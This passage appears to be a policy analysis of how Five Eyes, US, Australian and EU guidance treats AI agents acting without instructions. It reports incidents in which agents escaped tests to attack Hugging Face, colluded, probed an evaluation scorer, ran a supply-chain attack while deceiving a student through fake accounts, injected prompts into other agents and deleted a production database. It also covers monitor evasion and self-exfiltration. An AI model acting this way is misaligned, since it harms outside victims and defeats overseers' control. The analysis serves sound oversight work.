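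This only works for shortcuts that the developer thinks of or that come up in testing. It also depends on the agent behaving normally during the test, and the agencies warn that it may not. A company that buys a finished agent usually can't retrain it. It can give the agent explicit "do-not-do" rules, as the agencies recommend, but then it also has to foresee the shortcut.

The agencies suggest monitoring for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This could catch an agent whose goal an attacker had replaced. But the uptime agent would pass, because it was still pursuing the goal the company had approved when it disabled the updates. The maintenance agent would pass for the same reason.

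Comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour has a similar gap. It would expose an agent that claimed to be compressing old files while it deleted the logs, but not one that announced the deletion and then carried it out. It would also miss Claude Opus 4.6's open interference in Lynch and colleagues' simulations.

Least privilege and human approval work whatever the cause, because they restrict the action itself. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Either measure would have saved the company's security logs in all three versions of the deletion and in the malicious insider scenario.

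The uptime agent is harder to stop with approval requirements. The agencies recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and by whether they can be undone, and having people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Disabling updates is easy to reverse and does no visible damage at first, so a busy operator might well class it as routine. Least privilege is the better defence here, since an agent that only has to keep a server running may not need control over its update settings.

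The agencies allow several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, but add a human approver when the stakes are high. Human approval matters most if the agents are copies of one model.

They also tell operators to assess regularly whether an agent can get around guardrails, monitors and human approval. Such an assessment comes close to treating the agent as a potential opponent, but it measures only what the agent can do. A company would also have to watch how the agent responds to safeguards during its ordinary work.

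### AI security inside cyber security

The agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Established principles such as access management, continuous monitoring and layered defences therefore apply to them.

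This is a good argument about attackers, who can steal an agent's credentials much as they steal an employee's. It is weaker for misaligned goals, because older IT systems didn't choose how to pursue a goal. The agencies acknowledge some of the difficulty, noting that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents and that security tools and standards for agents are still immature.

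Even so, their conclusion is practical for an uncompromised model. A security team already controls permissions, collects logs and can suspend an account at night. If a company made a separate AI safety team responsible for misaligned agents, that team would need the same powers or have to ask for them during an incident. Unlike Vassilev and colleagues, the Five Eyes agencies don't suggest that an agent's own behaviour might be a matter for AI safety instead of security.

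The guidance also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that covers both fields, and cites the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for it. The method looks for harm that arises from interactions between components, even if none of them is faulty. It suits the uptime agent because the server and the update software both worked as designed, and the danger came from combining a crude goal with permission to change the update settings. A companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory, does the same for past incidents.

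### Threat modelling with incomplete lists

The agencies say organisations should build a threat model before deploying an agent, using up-to-date lists of risks, and suggest OWASP's GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS. The uptime agent fits OWASP's entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviours but isn't covered by ATLAS, so the choice between them matters in its case. The agencies don't mention this difference.

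The agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for language models concentrate on the vulnerabilities of those models, so they may miss some "attack vectors unique to agentic AI". This was already a little out of date for ATLAS, which had been adding techniques specific to agents since autumn 2025. The agencies mention OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents only in their list of further resources.

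The knowledge gap that the guidance describes also concerns attacks. To fill it, the guidance recommends sharing threat information, tracking malicious actors and their techniques, and building common taxonomies. Better records of attackers wouldn't help anyone foresee that an agent might disable updates. To foresee that, organisations would have to share reports of agents that misbehaved without being attacked.

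An omission from the threat model can also leave a gap in the tests, since the agencies recommend using threat models to choose evaluation scenarios. A team that relied on ATLAS alone would probably test how its agent responds to attacks, but might never test which shortcuts the agent takes when left alone with a difficult target.

### Reception and later use in Australia

Published criticism of the guidance seems scarce. Mayer Brown expresses a mild reservation in the Mondaq article, saying companies will benefit from considering the recommendations in the context of their business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk. The agencies don't appear to have replied. A small company could make the stronger complaint that the guidance has more than 100 recommendations and doesn't rank them, so it is hard to know where to begin.

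Australia has since applied the guidance to real cases without an outside attacker. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations to it after OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability. To get the solution to the test, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The agency advised organisations to ensure their agents have "strong model alignment", although for the most part only a developer can provide that.

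The second case was much more ordinary. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The user hadn't explicitly approved that method. The agency classified the incident under goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, the heading that contains the uptime example.

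The agent harmed the gym and the other customer, neither of whom had deployed it. For the gym, somebody else's misaligned agent is an outside threat, and limiting its permissions is the user's job. The agency therefore advised users to keep a human involved, and advised online services to expect agents that find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

On 24 September, the Australian Signals Directorate issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which it rates "High" on its home page.

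A month later, the agency's annual report went further than the May guidance, stating that "new threats have emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. In May, the six agencies had called such behaviour a risk. The change of word may not be deliberate, and the report is still largely about criminals and foreign states. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity over the year, up 80 per cent.

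## The US guidance of October 2026: incidents in which the agent is the source

In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies illustrated misaligned goals with an imaginary agent that turned off its server's updates. By October, US agencies had real incidents to work from, in which agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had got into the systems of outside organisations. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA then published a definition of incidents in which the agent is the source.

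### Tests that reached real organisations

In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face over three days, starting on 11 July. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents in the test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

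In July, the Australian Signals Directorate said the models had been trying to get the solution to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR's account deserves more weight because its investigation came later and looked at the agents' reasoning. On either account, the agents appear to have been trying to do well in the test.

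Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest of them in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its cybersecurity challenge between 25 and 28 July. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that 10 of the 122 runs went wrong and included 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The most serious incident lasted 34.5 hours. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had seen the domain of a programmer's email address inside its test environment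 and wrongly concluded that infecting the programmer's projects would give it control of the system it was supposed to attack.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the programmer. Two accounts, which he didn't realise were both run by an AI agent, argued with him online until he began to doubt his conclusion.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, groups the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

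Incidents like these seem to be rare. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article from the website BleepingComputer, mentions an unnamed laboratory that disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test was one in 12, probably in large part because the British institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. A laboratory can also count only the incidents it notices, and OpenAI did not recognise the agents in the Hugging Face attack as its own until a week after the attack ended.

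### The model, its training or the operator

These accounts differ on what caused the harm. The UK institute's researchers wrote that their own design choices and configurations had "enabled the behavior" to some degree, according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*. OpenAI's researchers reportedly traced the Hugging Face attack to training that had rewarded such behaviour. Lebanon24 got this claim through two other publications, so it needs some caution.

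Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, thinks agents may increasingly carry out large cyberattacks in place of people. He cites incidents at three AI companies as support in ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the British figures allow a rough check on how much the operator contributed. The agents took no unauthorised action in 112 of the 122 runs, and five of the seven models took none at all. Internet access and missing safeguards made the actions possible, but they can't explain why two models took them and five didn't. The check is rough because the institute may not have run every model equally often or on the same challenge.

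Explaining a model's behaviour by its training shows where the behaviour came from and who could correct it, as it did for Claude's blackmail, but the model is still a threat source. Hugging Face faced the same agents whether their training had rewarded hacking or they had learned it some other way.

In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the word "rogue" shifts blame from bad engineering and oversight to a model that was almost always doing what its developers had optimised it to do. He wants strict legal liability, so that developers and the companies using agents have a financial reason to build firm controls.

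Montel is right that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming its model. But who is legally responsible is a separate question from where the threat comes from. If a dog gets out through a gate its owner left open and bites a neighbour, the owner should pay, but the neighbour still has to watch out for the dog. Montel also worries that talk of rogue agents distracts companies from permissions and isolation. The US agencies' advice doesn't have this effect, because it starts with those controls.

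### What makes an event a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA give this advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary 14-page document. The executive order on the term "super intelligence" (SI) also led NIST to rename its AI centre CAISSI.

The new part of the document is its definition of an "SI control incident". CISA and the NSA had helped write the Five Eyes guidance five months earlier, which National Law Review overlooks when it calls this document the first government effort to advise designers and users of agents on reducing the risks.

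To qualify, an event must involve one or more agents taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight.

The agencies don't say how serious an action has to be to count as "significant". They say severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the organisation. They leave a common scoring method for future work, so for now each organisation has to set its own criteria. Two laboratories could therefore see the same behaviour and report different numbers of incidents.

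An action is **uninstructed** if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it, even if it serves a goal that the operator set. The UK institute told its agents to complete a hacking challenge, but it didn't tell them to invent people or attack a stranger's project.

The **limits** can be explicit or implicit, so an agent can breach them by impersonating someone even if the operator never wrote down a rule against it. This is sensible, because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. But it also lets an operator decide after an embarrassing event whether it had an implicit policy. The agencies reduce this problem by telling operators to give agents clear instructions about the scope of the task and any restrictions.

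The limits in this definition are those set by the agent's operator. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, the event was a control incident because they had exceeded the limits of OpenAI's test, regardless of Hugging Face's own rules.

A control incident does not have to harm anyone. The agencies say it may or may not affect an outside party, and they add a "near-miss" category for events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An earlier paper from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defined loss of control more narrowly, as a failure of human oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The British incident, which caused no known harm, fits the agencies' definition much more easily than RAND's.

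### Planted instructions, accidental rewards and mistakes

In a footnote, the agencies classify actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or an intentional backdoor. This is fairly clear for prompt injection, because an attacker wrote the instruction. It is less obvious for a backdoor, because the attacker may have finished work months before the agent acts, but the agencies trace the action to the person who built the behaviour into the model.

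Because of the word "intentionally", whether an incident counts as a control incident can depend on what the model's developer intended. Suppose two developers each train a model that breaks into other companies to improve its test score. One developer built in this behaviour on purpose, and the other rewarded it by accident. The models might behave identically, but only the second could cause a control incident. The agencies have therefore avoided asking whether a model has intentions, but investigators may still have to ask what its trainers intended. They can look for evidence of this in emails and training records.

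An operator's mistake doesn't mean that the agent was instructed to act as it did. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that exploits "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". Anthropic's faulty test configurations therefore wouldn't rule out a control incident. A test in which somebody mistakenly entered a real company's address as the target would be harder to classify, because the operator would have directed the attack and the agent would have done what it was told.

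The definition is also unclear about cases where one agent directs another. SC Media reports that agents in the British test left prompt injections for other AI systems. A literal reader could call the agent that left the injection an "adversarial source" and conclude that any agent that obeyed it was acting on instructions. That reading would defeat the definition's purpose, because no person had directed either agent. It makes more sense to trace the instructions back to their origin and treat the agents as a group, which the phrase "one or more SI agents" allows.

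### The reverse of the attack catalogues

NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS do not treat an uncompromised model as a threat source. The October definition does, but it excludes actions caused by an attacker, so an action stops counting towards a control incident if an investigator finds that it resulted from a planted instruction. NIST helped to write both the taxonomy and the definition, 19 months apart.

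The Hugging Face attack was a control incident for OpenAI and, under the statutory definition, a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, so two response teams could correctly use different terms for the same three days of events.

A control incident can also happen without any threat to information or computer systems. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. The guidance is broader than NIST's January request for information, which covered uncompromised models only when they threatened confidentiality, integrity or availability.

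The main difficulty with the definition is that an investigator has to know the cause before choosing the category. BleepingComputer's article, which the identity security company BeyondTrust sponsored, makes a similar complaint. According to Lebanon24, it argues that the agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident happens. The investigator works from an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, so the first question should be whose credentials the agent used.

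This is good advice for the first hour, although it also suits a company that sells identity security. It slightly misstates the test, because the agencies ask whether anyone directed the agent, not what the agent intended. An investigator can look for a planted instruction in the text the agent read, but there may be a lot of text and many actions to check. BeyondTrust found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt.

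ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that repeating the event may not help. If the agent behaves well the second time, the investigator still doesn't know why it misbehaved the first time.

Some events will be caused by both an injected instruction and the agent's own behavior. An attacker might plant an instruction to copy one file, and the agent might break into a second system on its own initiative to get it. The agencies say that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which suggests that they expect some incidents to have both causes. They don't explain how to weigh the two.

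NIST may divide incidents differently in its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. A person is normally responsible for misuse, so if NIST adopts this plan, the same part of the guide could cover both an agent acting for a criminal and an agent acting without instructions.

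### Ten practices for operators

The practices follow the stages of ordinary incident management. This table gives examples of what the agencies ask for under each:

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; restrict their network connections to an approved list; build a way to stop them quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Set severity scores; run drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders; work with external auditors |
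| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundaries; watch its reasoning, outputs and network traffic; place "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its boundaries |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; have testers attack the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model's weights, its environment, its logs and the actions that controls rejected |
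| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; cancel the credentials they used |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from verified copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
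| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Much of this guidance would also protect an organisation from human intruders. The agencies link many of the steps to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, and least privilege and network restrictions are long-standing advice. But some practices make little sense unless the agent itself might work against its operator.

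The agencies tell operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They single out copying a model's weights and running the model where nobody is monitoring it. Either would let an agent keep operating after its operator thought it had stopped.

National Law Review reports that operators should also treat a model's outputs as possible attacks on whatever monitors them. If another AI system checks the facts of an incident, it should come from a different model family, so that it is less likely to share the agent's faults. People should verify the key points too.

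The agencies also advise operators to use AI systems to red-team these controls only if an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. Otherwise the test itself could cause a control incident.

Recovery is harder when the incident happened during training, because the model may learn from it. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", or avoiding repairs that reinforce the behaviour or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, punishing a model only when a monitor catches it might teach it to avoid the monitor. In recommending this practice, the agencies treat training as a possible cause of future incidents while still treating the agent as the source.

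They also call for the organisation to assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes, and for senior management to be satisfied with those risks. One assessment can cover several runs. After an incident, the organisation should record why it decided to restart and what risk it accepted. Montel fears that all the blame will be put on the model, and these steps should make that harder because they leave a record of human decisions.

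### Where the reports go

At the reporting stage, organisations should first meet any legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and reporting to law enforcement. The agencies then ask them to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI at NIST and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without approval and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

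The broadest legal duty to report incidents, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, was not yet in force in late September. The act will require critical infrastructure organisations to report a cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. It takes effect only when CISA publishes final rules, and the government had missed target dates in October 2025 and May 2026. One security executive estimates that the act will cover about 316,000 organisations.

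If an AI laboratory's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would probably have to report the attack under those rules. It could describe the damage but would know little about the cause. The laboratory would have the agent's instructions, reasoning and training records, but unless some other law applied, it could choose whether to share them with CAISSI and the NSA. The description of the damage and the evidence about its cause could therefore go to different agencies, or one of them might never be reported.

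Reporting of near-misses depends even more on goodwill, because there may be no victim to complain. Eurasia Review argues for a common international format that records the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. This format would be especially useful while laboratories set their own criteria for significance, because readers could compare events even if the laboratories had classified them differently.

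National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also warns that preserving weights, reasoning and rejected actions could conflict with a company's privacy obligations and data deletion schedules. Companies would do better to resolve any such conflict before an incident.

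### Victims and deployed agents

On 3 December, TechRadar published a criticism of the practices by Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He argues that they neglect both the victims of rogue agents and the agents that companies already use. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that victims need more help, but the text of the practices supports part of his argument.

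The agencies tell operators to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident. They also want operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only passed through them to reach another target, and to send timelines and transcripts to the victims' own response teams.

But all ten practices are for the organisation that runs the agent. They don't cover how a victim can recognise that an intrusion came from somebody else's test, whom to contact or what evidence to request. Companies can use a readiness checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, to check whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what they would owe their customers.

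An operator also can't notify anyone until it knows what its agents did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test. In the British case, Demir investigated the code himself while the agent was still arguing with him through its accounts. An inbound reporting channel would have helped him only if he had known which organisation was running the agent.

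A victim can't demand the transcripts either, because the practices are voluntary. Contracts could help where the two companies already do business, and participants in NIST's May workshop asked for stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities. But a stranger like the programmer in the British incident has no contract with anyone involved.

Parnes's complaint about deployed agents is stronger, although the agencies don't exclude such agents. Their definition covers actions during an agent's "development, evaluation, or use", and they say the practices may also apply to deployers. But the practices are still mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA narrowed this audience further by emphasising pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards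 and other high-risk systems that aren't public.

PocketOS, the startup that lost its production database in May, shows the difficulty for an ordinary company. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

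The practices on least privilege and rapid shutdown would apply to PocketOS as well as to a laboratory. But a small company that rents access to a model usually can't preserve the model's weights, inspect its training or retrain it after an incident. The company would have to determine which practices it could follow itself and which depended on its supplier. The Five Eyes guidance of May is a better starting point for such a company because it covers buying agents and using them every day.

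IT Brew also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident with consequences such as exposed data, disruption or financial loss. The survey result supports Parnes's concern about deployed agents, but it doesn't separate attacks from uninstructed actions, so it can't show how many incidents would count as control incidents.

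NIST has acknowledged some of these gaps. On 2 November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and doing further work on sharing information about incidents. If carried out, these plans could answer much of Parnes's criticism.

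### CISA's alert about attackers who use agents

Six weeks after the October practices, CISA issued an alert about a different threat source, "cyber threat actors" who use software such as ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike to direct AI agents to carry out stages of an attack. The alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), is dated 30 November, and subscribers received it the next day.

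In this alert, the attacker is the source and the agent is the conduit. CISA says that the frameworks let attackers work faster, try more routes and target more organisations, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they look for. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that the agency didn't give a number.

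The alert is for organisations that an agent might attack, while the October practices, which CISA also signed, are for organisations whose own agent might misbehave, so the two don't contradict each other. Criminal use of agents also appears to be the more common problem, since CISA describes many incidents across the country and there are few known cases of agents breaking into companies without instructions.

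Most of CISA's advice would work against an agent whether a criminal or a badly contained test is behind its activity. That advice includes installing security updates promptly, dividing networks into separate parts, keeping logs on a protected platform and watching for sudden bursts of activity.

The difference affects how a defender can respond after finding the intruder. CISA tells organisations to rehearse their response to attacks that use these frameworks, but it doesn't mention that an intruding agent might have escaped from a test. If the agent had escaped, a laboratory might be able to stop it, identify the other systems it had reached and hand over a record of what it did. A company that assumed it was dealing with a criminal would have no reason to look for such a laboratory.

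## The European Union: attackers in the cybersecurity rules, loss of control in the code for large models

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whereas the US practices of October let an AI laboratory choose whether to tell the government why its agent attacked somebody. The Act is the EU's general law on AI. It dates from 2024 and takes effect in stages until 2028.

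The cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act are about attackers. The code of practice that helps developers of the largest models comply with the Act treats a model's own tendencies as a source of risk, and it counts AI models among the insiders a developer should guard against.

### Two paragraphs of Article 15

The Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in an electricity grid. Under the cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The paragraph then lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

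The last item is a flaw, not an attack. It probably refers to flaws that an attacker could use, because the paragraph opens with third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. A lawyer might still argue that misalignment is a flaw and that cybersecurity measures therefore have to address it. The reference to third parties may also leave out some human attackers. In the Five Eyes scenario, the malicious insider who asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs was an employee, not obviously a third party.

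Paragraph 4 covers harm without an attacker. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Suggested measures include backups and fail-safe plans. The paragraph fits the unreliable agents that worried the Princeton researchers, but it fits the maintenance agent less well because nothing in that agent broke when it deleted the security logs to free disk space, although a backup would still have saved them.

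The company in that example would probably have no duty under either paragraph. The requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply in late 2026. Even if they had, an agent that tidies a company's servers would be unlikely to count as high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for, not on how much damage it could do with its permissions.

### The European baseline standard

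ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers a much wider range of AI systems. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. It is voluntary for companies unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government's earlier *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* explained that this work focused on security risks to AI, not on safety or "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". An uncompromised model that harms its operator's data falls outside that focus.

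ETSI doesn't list threat sources as such. It names attacks, from which a reader can work out who the attackers are:

- outsiders who poison training data or plant instructions in text that a model reads
- customers who misuse a model's interface to copy or poison the model
- users who work out private training data from a model's answers
- suppliers of insecure or poorly documented components

Neither misalignment nor specification gaming appears in the standard. Some provisions would still restrain an uncompromised model, though. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

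| Provision | Force | Effect on the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | Shall | Unclear, since the agent did not fail in the ordinary sense |
| Grant only the permissions on other systems that the AI system's function requires | Shall | Might have kept it away from the security logs |
| Log the system's actions | Shall | Would record the deletion, if the record survived |
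| Build in the means for human oversight | Should | Could have held the deletion for approval |
| Make sure a known good state can be restored | Should | Could have brought the logs back |
| Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour | Should | Would help only after the deletion |

The requirement on permissions is the most useful of these, but its effect depends on how the company describes the agent's job. An agent that frees disk space has to delete something, but it doesn't have to delete the security logs. No provision specifically denies agents access to logs.

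ETSI gives data poisoning and data drift as two examples of what might cause unexpected behaviour. Drift happens when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. It needs no attacker, so ETSI does recognise that a model can go wrong without one. But drift mostly makes a model less accurate, which doesn't explain why an accurate model would use harmful means to reach its goal.

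### Loss of control as a systemic risk

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry that risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a Future of Life Institute website that reproduces the text.

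Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

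Signatories have to assess four systemic risks for every model in this class. Three are mainly about models that help people do harm: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It can arise without an attacker, through misalignment, deception, self-replication or resistance to changes in the model's goals.

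This is harder to meet than the US definition of a control incident. The company with the missing logs could still stop its maintenance agent and change its instructions. Someone could argue that it had failed to "reliably direct" the agent, but a single bad deletion is much less serious than the large-scale harm that the Act means by systemic risk.

The code also lists ten "propensities", or tendencies of a model, as possible sources of systemic risk. They include misalignment with human intent or values, unreliable performance, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the model's position would have. This definition is practical because nobody has to decide whether a model can itself break the law. METR found what could fairly be called collusion among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

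The drafters called these tendencies "systemic risk sources", going further than the Five Eyes agencies, who avoided calling the model a threat source. But the drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because the latter "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity".

The code requires developers who sign it to test for propensities as well as capabilities, to include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and to reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities during a test. The rules for acting on the results are weaker on propensities. Developers must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and "may" also take its propensities into account. Two models with equal hacking skills could therefore be in the same tier even if only one of them attacks third parties without being asked. Developers must still consider everything they learned from the assessment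 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but they don't have to set a threshold for bad behaviour.

### AI models among the insider threats

A separate part of the chapter, on security, requires signatories to specify the "threat actors" they are protecting their models against, including outside hackers and insiders. The glossary defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks of a model. Its examples include disgruntled employees and "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

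An AI model can therefore be a threat actor under the code, whereas CISA's definition of an insider refers to a person. The code's appendix on security measures also includes "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" among the insider threats developers should guard against.

The measures that follow are less ambitious than this wording suggests. Two of the four, background checks and training, apply to staff. The third is to run models in sandboxes, which is sensible but does not reliably prevent self-exfiltration. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment through an unknown flaw in a proxy for software packages, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

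The fourth measure, against sabotage, is to check training data for signs of tampering. That might catch a model that mislabels data for its successor, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Lynch and colleagues' simulation, but it wouldn't catch one that quietly alters an experiment or code. Developers can do more, and their general duty to protect against sabotage may require it, but the appendix includes no guidance on how.

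These security measures also protect only the developer's own model and the infrastructure it runs on, not a customer's log files or Hugging Face's servers. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download, and the measures no longer apply once the developer publishes the model's weights. The word "hostile" limits the measures further, since an agent that deletes logs to free disk space isn't hostile in any ordinary sense.

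### Who supervises, and who receives reports

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office can take over this role when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it.

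Cyber agencies have only a small part in this. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a permanent seat on the Act's advisory forum but no power over a model's developer. A national cyber agency supervises AI systems only if its government gives it that job. Its usual duties come from other laws, mainly NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of organisations in sectors such as energy, health and water.

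The two laws also define incidents differently. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that computer systems provide. Organisations must report significant incidents, which are those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

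The code connects the two definitions by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, including self-exfiltration, to the events that developers of large models report. The resulting duties look like this:

| | High-risk system | Large general-purpose model | Organisation under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's developer | The affected organisation |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where applicable, national AI authorities | National cyber authority or incident response team |
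| First deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notification |
| Position in late 2026 | Not yet in force | AI Office can enforce since August | In force through national laws |

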